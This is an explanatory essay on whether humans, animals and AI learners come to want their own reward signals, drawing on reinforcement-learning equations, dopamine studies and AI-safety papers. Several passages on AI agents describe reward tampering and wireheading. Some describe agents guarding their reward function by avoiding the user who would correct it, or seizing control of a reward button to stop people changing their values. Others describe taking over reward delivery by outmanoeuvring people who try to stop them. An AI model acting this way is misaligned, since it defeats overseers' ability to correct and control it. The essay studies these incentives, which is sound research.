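# Whether humans and animals want their own reward signals

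## What it would mean to want a reward signal

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which an internal signal strengthens whatever the learner did shortly before. Psychologists have studied it in animals since the late nineteenth century, neuroscientists look for the signal in the brain, and computer scientists train machines on the same principle. This description leaves open whether a learner, even one as simple as a hungry rat in a test chamber, comes to pursue the signal itself, the things in the world that set it off, or neither.

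A rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats. Taste receptors on its tongue send impulses to the brain, where several systems respond to the food as good and together produce a signal that reaches many other areas. The signal strengthens connections between nerve cells that were active a moment earlier, including those that moved the paw to the lever. These connections stay open to change for a short time after use, so a late signal can still affect them. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, describes experiments in which this window lasted up to ten seconds. When the rat returns to the chamber the next day, it presses the lever sooner. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called the general pattern the law of effect: animals tend to repeat actions that led to pleasant outcomes and drop those that led to unpleasant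 ones.

The rat might want the pellet, the taste, the relief from hunger, a feeling of pleasure or the signal. It might also want none of them, if the sight of the lever now merely triggers a press. Hardly anyone would suggest that it wants the last link in this chain, the changed connections, although the signal affects learning only through them.

### The signal and its neighbours

A *rewarding outcome* is an event in the world that normally sets off the reward signal, such as eating the pellet. The *reward signal* itself strengthens or weakens what the learner just did, and it can be a quantity inside the learner or a number that a programmer feeds to a training algorithm. Sutton and Barto doubt that an animal's brain contains a single master signal, and they treat the reward in their equations as an abstraction that sums up the effect of many neural systems. For an animal, then, "wanting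 the reward signal" can only mean wanting that combined effect.

A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. The lever has no taste, but the rat learns to value it highly because pressing it brings food. A *policy* is the learned rule that turns situations into actions, and it is enough on its own to determine behaviour. Sutton and Barto explain that learners that choose by value estimates seek the situations with the highest value, which may not be those with the highest immediate reward.

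*Pleasure* is a feeling. The textbook likens reward to pleasure and pain, but only as an analogy, and its definition of a reward signal doesn't include feeling. In principle, a signal could train an animal that felt nothing when it arrived. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, from "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes their explanation that they keep the quotation marks because "wanting" in this sense need not involve a conscious goal. "Liking" and "wanting" usually rise and fall together. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes addiction as the most prominent exception, in which the pull of the drug stays very strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure.

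The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls does not separate "wanting" from "liking" in this way. His theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, is that a single specification of a goal object explains both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion it has on getting it. He considers this simpler, since genes that specify a goal have to produce both. On either view, neither "wanting" nor "liking" is by definition the reward signal, which is defined by its effect on later behaviour.

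These things are easy to confuse, partly because the everyday word "reward" covers all of them and partly because they occur together. Within seconds of a press, the rat has its pellet, the signal has fired, the animal has presumably enjoyed the food, and its value estimates have shifted. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Sutton and Barto note that different reward-related signals in the brain correlate so highly that only carefully designed experiments can distinguish them.

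### The prediction error

Most of the learning algorithms in the textbook do not use the raw reward to drive learning. They first correct it for what the learner had expected. The corrected quantity is the *prediction error*, written δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that just arrived, V(now) is the value estimate of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the estimate for the situation it is entering. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, for example, a reward three steps away counts for 0.81 of its size. A positive δ means things turned out better than the learner expected, and a negative δ means they turned out worse. After each step the learner moves V(now) by a fraction of δ called the learning rate.

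Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice. Let r = 1 for the juice and r = 0 for everything else, with γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the waiting period stays at 0. The trial ends with the juice, so V(next) is 0 there.

On the first trial, the monkey expects nothing. The tone produces no error, and the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Adding half of that error to the tone's value raises it to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the juice, now partly expected, produces an error of only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the error at the tone rises to 0.75 and the error at the juice falls to 0.25.

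| Trial | Value of tone before | Error at tone | Error at juice | Value of tone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

If the juice did not come on a fourth trial, the error at that moment would be 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the value of the tone would fall by half that amount. In each row of the table the two errors sum to 1, so learning moves the surprise from the juice to the tone without reducing the total. The surprise would disappear only if something earlier came to predict the tone. Many midbrain dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like δ, although *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over how closely the two match.

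In the example, r stays at 1 because the juice is as rewarding on the third trial as on the first. Only the error it causes shrinks. Sutton and Barto therefore keep the name "reward signal" for r and call δ the reinforcement signal, since δ does the strengthening. The broad sense of "reward signal" given above covers both, but wanting r would differ from wanting δ. A learner that wanted r could be content with the same juice after the same tone forever. If it instead wanted positive values of δ, it would stop getting them once the whole sequence became routine, and so would have a reason to seek out surprises.

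### What trains a learner and what it aims at

We can't tell from the equations which of these, if either, a learner wants. Sutton and Barto describe a design in which one component learns to predict reward and another learns how to act, both using δ. Training moves the first component's errors towards zero, while the second, in their words, "works to keep δ as positive as possible". That phrase describes the direction in which training changes the second component, which can happen without the component having δ as a goal.

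The same ambiguity affects the textbook's statement that a learner's only objective is to maximise the total reward it receives over the long run. This is fine as the definition of a problem, because it specifies how to score a learner, but what a trained learner is trying to get is an empirical question that a definition can't settle. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on AI systems trained by reinforcement, Turner (2022) singles out the textbook among works that he thinks confuse how a learner is scored with what it is trying to get.

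Biologists similarly distinguish why evolution favoured a trait from how the trait works now. A taste for sweet things presumably spread because it led animals to energy-rich foods. But the taste is for sweetness itself, so a person can enjoy a drink sweetened with saccharin even while knowing that it provides almost no energy. Turner makes the same point about inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an animal's success in passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. Evolution selected for fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it. The fact that selection favoured something therefore doesn't by itself show that the result aims at it.

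The example doesn't rule out that selection for X sometimes produces an aim at X, and reward could be one of those cases. Evolution and learning also use different criteria. The researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in the comments on Turner's essay that the signal that trains a person within a lifetime responds to things like hunger, sex and friendship, not to genetic fitness. In the rat, evolution shaped which tastes set off the signal, and the signal then shaped the pressing. The rat may be aiming neither to spread its genes nor to get the signal.

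A more direct reason also explains why training on reward doesn't settle what a learner aims at. Turner imagines a learner that gets reward if and only if it reaches a certain goal, which is also the only red object around. Training then favours getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects equally. The pellet, its taste and the reward signal likewise go together in the rat's chamber. Turner argues that policy training will usually produce a learner that aims at something other than reward, but other researchers dispute this.

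### The choice test

To tell which of the possible aims a learner has, we have to separate things that training joined, such as reward and the completed task. Turner calls a learner a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. In his example, such a learner would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and receive no reward.

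The definition concerns choices only. A learner can meet it without any inner representation of reward and without any planning.

Testing this in a rat would require two levers. One delivers a pellet while the experimenter blocks the reward signal that food normally triggers, and the other triggers the signal without a pellet. Once the rat knows what each lever does, it should choose the first if it wants food and the second if it wants the signal. If it wants neither and is acting only from habit, it should keep pressing whichever lever looks more like the one it used before, at least for a while.

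Humans and animals almost never face this choice in ordinary life. A rat that has pressed a lever a thousand times for pellets has each time chosen food and the signal together over neither. Every press fits all the answers equally well, so more presses of the same kind don't help decide between them. Much the same is true of people who eat, work or see their friends.

*Wireheading* means obtaining the reward signal directly, without the outcome that normally triggers it. The name refers to electrodes in the brain. In *self-stimulation*, an animal or person acts to deliver electrical or light stimulation to its own brain. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the learner, even when it happens inside the learner's body, because they assume the learner cannot change it at will, however much it knows about it. An animal with a working electrode and a lever breaks this assumption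 because it has some control over its reward signal.

One limit of the test is that a learner might seize control of the signal for some purpose other than reward. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI system would probably want control of its reward button to stop people from changing its values. That would be a bid for power and would not be evidence that the system wants reward.

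Wanting pleasure may also differ from wanting a reward signal. Turner guesses that most people about to eat pizza, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He takes this as a sign that experience motivates people to some degree. But his guess is about pleasure, and it would be evidence about wanting the reward signal only if the two were the same or closely tied. Turner says he does not know how pleasure relates to prediction error in the brain.

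Wanting reward can also be a matter of degree. Byrnes suggests that a learner whose early rewards all came from completing a task might end up wanting the completed task, the reward, or both to different extents. A learner that wanted both might choose differently if the amounts on offer changed, so a single choice between fixed amounts is weak evidence about its general aims.

### Before and after direct contact

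A learner may want the signal before it has ever obtained it directly, or only afterwards. The two call for different explanations.

Ordinary reinforcement is enough to make an animal want its reward signal once it has experienced the signal directly. Suppose a rat accidentally presses a lever that delivers the reward signal through an electrode in its brain. The signal strengthens whatever the rat just did, so the rat presses again. The rat doesn't need any concept of a reward signal for this to happen, and it need not have wanted the signal when it worked for pellets. Turner grants that a machine that hit its own reward button while exploring would likewise become more likely to hit it again. He would keep the button away from the machine until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, which he compares to keeping cocaine out of a crib until the child can foresee addiction.

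Wanting the signal beforehand requires more. One way is for the learner to represent the signal and foresee that some action will produce it. This requires *model-based* learning, in which a learner predicts the results of its actions and chooses among them. *Model-free* learning relies on stored habits and values, which contain nothing about a source of reward the learner has never encountered. Turner describes another way, in which someone regularly thinks about how rewarding pizza will be just before eating it. The reward that follows strengthens those thoughts along with the others that led to eating, and over time the person acts more often for the sake of reward. A person who has read about brain stimulation can want it in particular, but a rat that has never had an electrode presumably cannot.

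A rat that works hard for brain stimulation therefore shows what direct contact with the signal can do. How hard it works and what it gives up show how strong the resulting preference is, but not what the animal wanted before the electrode was implanted. The choices of people who know about a powerful drug but have never taken it are better evidence of what someone wants before such contact, although fear of illness or the law can also affect those choices. Someone who clearly refuses the drug might still want it strongly after taking it. Turner suggests that people usually refuse to wirehead because they already care about other things and can see that the person they would become would no longer care about them.

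Repeated testing makes the distinction harder to draw. The signal strengthens whichever choice produces it, so a subject that takes the signal without the outcome becomes more likely to do so again. Nothing strengthens the choice of the outcome without the signal, and that habit may fade. A rat that initially preferred food could drift towards the signal during the test, so its first informed choice may not measure the same thing as its hundredth.

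## What learning theory predicts

Whether a learner will pursue a reward signal it has never obtained directly depends partly on how its learning algorithm uses the signal. Some algorithms use reward only to adjust the policy after an action. Others predict reward and choose actions based on that prediction, and many designs fall in between.

### Reward as a multiplier

*Policy-gradient* methods are model-free and adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, called REINFORCE, makes this change after an action:

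Δθ = α(r − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, such as the connection strengths of an artificial neural network, and Δθ is the change in them. The policy π assigns a probability to each action available in a situation s, and π(a|s) is the probability of the action a that the learner took. The gradient ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest, and the learning rate α scales the step. The reward after the action is r, and b is a baseline, often the average of recent rewards. The update makes the action more likely in that situation if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

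Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, θ, and presses a lever with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise does nothing. At θ = 0, it presses half the time. The gradient after a press is one minus the probability of pressing, or 0.5. If the press brings r = 1, with b = 0 and α = 0.5, then θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the probability of pressing rises to about 0.56. If the press brings r = 10 instead, θ rises by 2.5 and the probability rises to about 0.92.

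In both cases the policy computes its probabilities from θ and s alone, and the reward only scales the change to θ after the action. If a programmer switched the reward off after training and froze θ, the policy would keep pressing at the same rate. A large reward for an action the learner has never taken has no effect, because the update applies only to actions it takes.

Turner starts from this role of reward in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something worth having. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen whatever led the robot to recognise the trash and pick it up. Later the robot works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but Turner sees no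 reason the robot would want that, since its training strengthened ways of dealing with trash rather than a pursuit of updates.

His pizza example applies the same reasoning to people. Someone goes out for pizza after work, thinking that it will be fun to see friends and that the shop is nearby. The first bite triggers reward, and the brain has to work out which earlier thoughts and decisions led to it, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. Because none of them was about reward, the person becomes keener on friends and pizza shops but not on reward. If the person already had reward in mind, the bite would strengthen that thought too.

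Turner sees no particular reason to expect every learner to think about reward early in training. He argues that a robot trained to put trash away in a blue room could come to act for the sake of blue walls as easily as for reward. The comparison seems weak for a learner with many tasks. If the robot moves to a white room, it can succeed without blue walls, but success still brings reward. Turner himself raises a similar objection, that a learner that solves mazes and writes sonnets might have its thoughts about reward strengthened by both tasks and its thoughts about mazes only by mazes. He replies that training favours doing the rewarded activities just as strongly.

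The pizza story is also less precise than the equation, which includes actions but not thoughts. Turner originally claimed in his essay that policy-gradient training strengthens the computations that came before the reward. He withdrew this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general, and now claims only that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. He still expects intelligent learners to develop a weaker, secondary interest in reward. He thinks the strongest remaining evidence that a learner can value reward for its own sake is that some people strongly do.

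### A lever and an untried button

Suppose a learner is in a chamber with a food lever and a button. Pressing the lever delivers a pellet, which produces a reward signal of r = 1. Pressing the button produces a reward signal of r = 10 directly, without food, but the learner has never pressed it.

A learner that chooses by value estimates might use Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate for every action in every situation. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, sets out the full update, which includes the value of the best action in the next situation. If each trial ends with a single press, that part drops out. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update becomes

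new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (r − old estimate)

Both estimates start at 0, and the learner happens to press the lever first. Its estimate for the lever climbs towards 1, just as the value of the tone did in the juice example, while the estimate for the button stays at 0. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, therefore keeps pressing the lever and misses a reward ten times as large. If it presses the button by accident, the estimate for the button rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, and the learner presses the button from the next trial on.

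How long the button stays untried depends on how the learner explores. Under a common rule that Aronowitz describes, the learner usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it presses the untried button on 5% of trials, so it takes 20 trials on average to find the button and has a less than 1% chance of missing it for 100 trials. High starting estimates also lead the learner to try the button. If both estimates began at 5, one press of the lever would lower the lever's estimate to 3, and the learner would press the button next. In both cases, the learner first tries the button without wanting the signal.

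Mathematicians have proved that some value learners must end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything often enough. Turner points out that such a learner would cross the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. He thinks the proofs don't apply to real learners, since anything that tried every possible action would soon kill itself. This is a good reply to the general proofs, but it gives little reason to think that a learner won't come to seek out a reward button within reach, because it needs to press the button only once.

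A learner with an accurate model of the chamber can predict that the lever brings a pellet and a signal of 1, and that the button brings no pellet and a signal of 10. If it scores its plans by predicted signal, it presses the button immediately, without having tried it before. Another planner might make the same predictions but score its plans by the learned values of their outcomes. It has learned that a pellet is worth about 1, but it has learned no value for a current in its brain, which it scores at 0. It therefore presses the lever, because its scoring doesn't use the predicted signal.

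| Learner | Before any contact | After one accidental press |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy value learner | Lever (about 1 against 0) | Button (5 against about 1) |
| Planner scoring by predicted signal | Button (10 against 1) | Button (10 against 1) |
| Planner scoring by learned values of outcomes | Lever (about 1 against 0) | Button (5 against about 1), if it goes on learning |

The greedy learner and the planner that scores outcomes make the same choices in the table, but only the planner can foresee the accident. If its model includes the fact that one press would make it value the button more, it can predict that it would then stop collecting pellets. That would be a loss by its present values, so it has a reason to fence off the button.

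### Refusing a drug in advance

Byrnes thinks that people resemble the planner that scores outcomes. His argument in *Reward Function Design* concerns actor-critic learners, the textbook's two-part design in which one component predicts reward and another learns to act. The *reward function* is the rule that turns events into a reward signal, and the *value function* is the learner's whole set of value estimates. Such a learner evaluates an elaborate plan with its value function, because the reward function responds only once the plan is under way. Training brings the two functions into closer agreement in familiar situations, but they can differ in new ones.

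Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted. He describes this as a conflict in which the reward function would score taking the drug as good, the value function scores it as bad, and the value function wins. Some people go further and take medication, such as disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Byrnes calls this editing one's own reward function to agree with one's values.

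The example is good evidence against the idea that people pursue only the largest immediate signal. It is weaker evidence against a far-sighted interest in the signal, because addiction also brings withdrawal, illness and lost pleasures. Suppose a drug gives a signal of 10 on the first day and −1 on each of the next 20 days. A planner that maximized only the total signal would refuse it, since the total is −10. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the later losses shrink to about −7.9, and the same planner would accept. To distinguish this planner from one that scores outcomes, we would need a drug that gave the signal without later losses. Almost all real drugs bring such losses, so counting how many people use or avoid them can't distinguish the two planners by itself.

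Byrnes doesn't think the value function is sure to stay independent of the reward function either. With more experience, it fits the reward function more closely, including the reward function's mistakes, and he treats wireheading as a special case of fitting too well. Stopping all such learning at some point would prevent this, but he thinks that solution is too crude.

### Can learners come to plan for reward?

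Critics of Turner's conclusion reply that it applies better to simple learners than to capable ones. People make their important decisions by imagining consequences, and a planner that accurately estimated the total future reward from each plan and chose the plan with the highest total would be optimising reward in a straightforward sense. Some critics think people already do this, but badly. A person who imagines a life of artificial bliss may also picture the family left behind, and that vivid image can outweigh a great deal of predicted pleasure. On this view, a better reasoner would come closer to choosing the plan with the most total reward.

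Such a learner may notice that its value estimates don't match the reward it expects. If the estimates are forecasts of reward, the mismatch is a mistake, and we would expect an intelligent learner to correct it. But if the estimates are simply what the learner uses to choose, knowing how large a signal the button would produce doesn't by itself give it a reason to change them or to press the button.

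Aronowitz notes that model-based methods can revise the values along a whole future path before the learner acts. Such a learner could imagine pressing the button, use the predicted r = 10 in its update, and raise the button's value from 0 to 5 without touching it. The version of the outcome planner above does not update its values in this way. To apply this to people, we would have to know how much reading or hearing about a reward changes the value they place on it. Most people who learn how cocaine acts on the brain don't seem to crave it as a result, which suggests that the effect is limited, though there may still be one.

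Another reply is that policy-gradient training can itself produce learners that track reward. Suppose a network with no memory chooses between two slot machines. The left one pays 1 and the right one pays 0, so REINFORCE trains the network to choose left. If we then freeze its weights and swap the payouts, it keeps choosing left forever. But suppose the network has a memory, receives its own past rewards as input, and is trained in a world where the payouts swap from time to time. With its weights frozen after training, it still changes machines after a handful of failures. The update equation is the same, but past rewards are now part of the state s. So reward is absent from the policy's input only as long as information about it doesn't reach the learner some other way. In animals it plainly can, since they taste the food that triggers the signal.

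The reply is right that the training method alone doesn't settle what the learner is like, but it doesn't show that the network wants reward. The network may be using past rewards as a clue to which machine pays out, much as a driver uses a fuel gauge without wanting the needle to point to full. To find out, we would have to offer the network a way to raise its reward reading without a payout, which its training didn't include.

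### Agents that control their own reward channel

In more formal work, researchers define an agent as one that maximises reward, then analyse what it would do if it could reach the machinery that delivers the reward. Their results therefore describe an agent that judges plans by the reward signal they would lead to, but don't establish whether any training process would produce such an agent.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) modelled their agents on AIXI, an idealised learner with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience. They gave each agent a *delusion box*, a device that can alter all of the agent's observations before they reach it. The reward is part of what the agent observes, so the agent can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

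Whether it does so depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, because even in a world without a box the agent can't earn more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

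P > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure before it switches. With r̄ = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%, because an agent that already earns a lot honestly has less to gain. These are upper limits, so the agent might switch when it is less sure.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with others that don't seek reward. One has a goal, but it judges from its observations whether it has achieved the goal, so it uses the box to make the goal appear achieved. Another tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from inputs it wrote itself. The agents that constantly use the box all care about what arrives at their senses, and reward is one example of that. These results are less firm than theorems, because Ring and Orseau present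 them as "statements" with supporting "arguments", though they give proofs where they can.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares the reward-maximising agent to a drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information, which it needs if it can come to harm. The paper argues that when the surrounding world can rewrite the agent's program, an agent with a delusion box will, under reasonable conditions, act exactly as if its only task were to survive, because survival keeps the maximum reward coming.

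Bill Hibbard's proposed solution, which he defends in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, is for the agent to score the state of the world as its model represents it, rather than its observations. Falsified observations would then bring it no benefit, as long as its model represented them as false. The proposal requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad one has more pressing problems, such as accidentally harming itself, as he might if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

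*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes corrupting the information that reaches the reward function, as the delusion box does, from changing the reward function itself. It illustrates changing the reward function with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines the reward for rocks and another the reward for diamonds, and each can be +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the settings start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The settings are corrected if the agent visits the user's square, but the agent can also flip them itself by standing on another square.

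With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the reward is 0 at the original settings and 2 if both settings are +1. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both to +1 and collects everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent should instead judge imagined futures by its current reward function. By that standard, flipping the diamond setting gains nothing, because a diamond in the goal area still counts as −1.

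If such an agent foresees that a new reward function would change how it acts later, it has a reason to protect the old one, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it ignores this effect, it neither avoids the user nor tampers with the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues derive these results under explicit assumptions, for instance that the reward function can influence the world only through the agent's actions. Their method can rule out an incentive to tamper but can't establish that one exists.

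An agent that protects its settings can turn down a larger reward signal even when it knows how large the signal is, because it uses its present standards to judge the future in which it would get the signal. A person who refuses a drug for fear of wanting it afterwards makes much the same choice.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must learn its goal from experience. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent can form at least two hypotheses. Reward might depend on that state of the world, or on the sending of the reward. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, for the same reason that an observer can't tell what a rat wants from a thousand presses of a food lever. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis about sending,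 and that the agent therefore has an incentive to intervene in how its reward arrives.

The conclusion depends on several further conditions. The agent must be able to think of the hypothesis about sending, and it mustn't begin with a strong bias against it. Testing the two hypotheses must seem worthwhile to the agent. Its available actions must include some way of taking over the reward, and if people try to stop it, it must be able to outmanoeuvre them. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that the condition on actions fails for simple systems that can do only a few things.

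The condition about bias may be the least likely to hold for people. Evolution could have equipped the brain to attach value to foods, faces and places more readily than to its own internal signals, and an agent with such a bias might never seriously consider the hypothesis that the sending of the signal determines its reward. The argument also assumes that an agent will try to maximise reward once it has worked out where reward comes from. The planner that scores outcomes doesn't do this. It could accept that hypothesis and still prefer the pellet.

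### What reward corresponds to in people

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as the maximisation of the expected total of a single received signal. A machine's designers provide this signal, but Juechems and Summerfield pointed out in 2019 that nobody provides one to an animal. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation like any other, and the brain has to work out its value.

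In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reward has two roles in the theory that are hard to combine. It has to be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce, so that it can train a newborn. It also has to be what the person is ultimately trying to get, and people try to get things like truth and fairness. He compares three accounts of what could fill both roles, and wireheading is a useful test of each.

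*Nativism* identifies reward with innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and bodily harm. It fits the learning equations well, but if people are trying to maximise these signals, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that produces them. De Font-Reaulx objects that we regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection. He also thinks nativism reduces love and science to means of getting the signal. A nativist can answer the first objection by pointing out that the greedy learner in the chamber also ignored the button until it had pressed it once. On this view, people refuse because their learned values don't yet reflect the reward the button gives, and the real test is whether they still refuse after trying it. This reply works only if nativism drops the claim that people are already trying to get the signal and keeps the claim that the signal trains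 them.

The *goal-based view* identifies reward with achieving what a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children do well. It easily explains why someone would refuse the button, since pressing it achieves none of these goals. It has more trouble explaining where the goals come from. If people learn them, the learning seems to need a prior target, which the goals were supposed to provide. The view also has trouble explaining why someone who has tried the button might start to crave it. That person must have acquired a new goal, and the obvious explanation is that they learned it through the innate signal the nativist proposes, which strengthens whatever came before it.

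De Font-Reaulx's own view, *evidentialism*, separates what trains a learner from what it aims at. The mind aims at a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and an innate reward signal is evidence about that quantity. He compares this to sight, where the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate an object's distance, but the estimate is about the object rather than the retina. Turner also makes this distinction, but he expects training to produce many different values. De Font-Reaulx thinks all motivation tracks basic value and only the estimates of it change.

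On this account, a signal from an electrode is misleading evidence. A person who knows its source can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion. In the chamber, a learner that trusted the button's signal would raise its estimate from 0 to 5, but one that recognised the signal as manufactured would leave it at 0. The direct-learning agents of Everitt and colleagues similarly treat information from the user as evidence about the reward function the user intended, so they gain nothing by falsifying it.

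De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary error-driven learning can still arrive at the right values if the signal is correct on average, but not if it is systematically misleading. In his example of a misleading signal, healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar. Addiction could be another such case, in which a drug keeps raising its estimated value faster than reflection can lower it. This lets evidentialism explain both why one person resists the drug and why another gives in, but it also makes the account hard to refute without a prediction of when reflection should succeed. The account is also hard to refute because de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its effect on motivation and doesn't claim that anything in the world corresponds to it.

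The accounts make different predictions about someone who has felt the direct signal and then learns that an electrode produced it. Evidentialism predicts that this knowledge should weaken the signal's pull, at least in a person who reflects on it. Nativism gives no reason to expect the pull to weaken, since the signal is just as strong whatever its source. On the goal-based view, the effect would depend on whether the person had come to want the feeling for its own sake or wanted it as a sign of something else.

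## What dopamine neurons signal

An electrode can give an animal its reward signal only if it reaches the right cells, and the learning equations don't specify which cells those are. Researchers have mostly focused on dopamine neurons. These cells are in the midbrain and release the chemical messenger dopamine over wide areas, including the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. By the 1990s, several findings had linked these neurons to reward. For example, cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it, and animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food.

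### Recordings from monkeys

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) draws on about a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Most of the neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or got a drop of juice, but not when it felt a puff of air on its hand or got a drop of salty water in its mouth.

In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then got juice. At first, its dopamine neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, they fired below their usual rate when the juice would have come. No external cue marked that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the brain must have kept track of the expected time.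 Juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst of firing again.

This is how δ behaved in the juice example. A signal for reward itself would respond to every drop of juice but not to a light. It also wouldn't dip when the juice failed to come, because the reward at that moment is zero, as it is at any other moment without juice.

The match was good but not perfect. The responses occurred in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons, and sometimes in fewer within a single experiment. In Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), *Responses of monkey dopamine neurons to reward and conditioned stimuli*, only 25% of 76 neurons responded to juice while the monkeys were learning new tasks. Dopamine neurons also responded to new objects that made the monkey turn and look, usually for only the first few presentations.

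The bursts were also much the same for apple and juice. According to the 1997 paper, an animal guided by this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain presumably keep track of what the reward was. An animal that cared only about the burst would have no preference between apple and juice if the bursts were equal.

If a monkey wanted its own prediction errors, its choices would depend on how it weighed positive errors against negative ones. Suppose one light is always followed by one drop of juice, and another by two drops or none with equal probability. Once the monkey has learned this, it values each light at one drop. The outcome then produces no error after the first light, and an error of +1 or −1, equally often, after the second. A monkey that wanted positive errors and didn't mind negative ones would always choose the second light. A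 monkey that wanted the highest total would have no reason to prefer either, and could do better only by finding something it had undervalued.

Animals return to the same place for food they fully expect. This counts against the idea that they want only prediction errors, though habit could explain some of it. Unlike expected food, an electrode can make dopamine neurons fire no matter how well the animal predicts the stimulation, so in principle the prediction error signal need never fade.

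### Making the neurons fire

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out that recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning. To test this, experimenters have to produce the bursts themselves, which they can do with optogenetics. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive channel into chosen neurons, and light from an implanted fibre then makes those neurons fire.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used this method in rats with a procedure called blocking. Over about two weeks, the rats learned that a sound meant sugar water. For the next four days, a flashing light came on with the sound, and the sugar water followed as before. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the sugar water and there is no error to learn from. If the bursts act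 as a prediction error, adding one when the sugar water arrives should make the rats learn about the light.

When the light came on alone the next day, the stimulated rats spent more time at the sugar port on the first trial than two control groups did. One control group lacked the light-sensitive channel, and the other received its stimulation between trials. The effect was short-lived, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

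In further tests, the experimenters replaced the sugar with plain water, and later with nothing. Rats usually lose interest quickly when this happens. Rats that received stimulation when they expected sugar kept coming to the port, and some of the effect lasted into the next day, when they received none. The artificial burst seems to have offset part of a negative δ.

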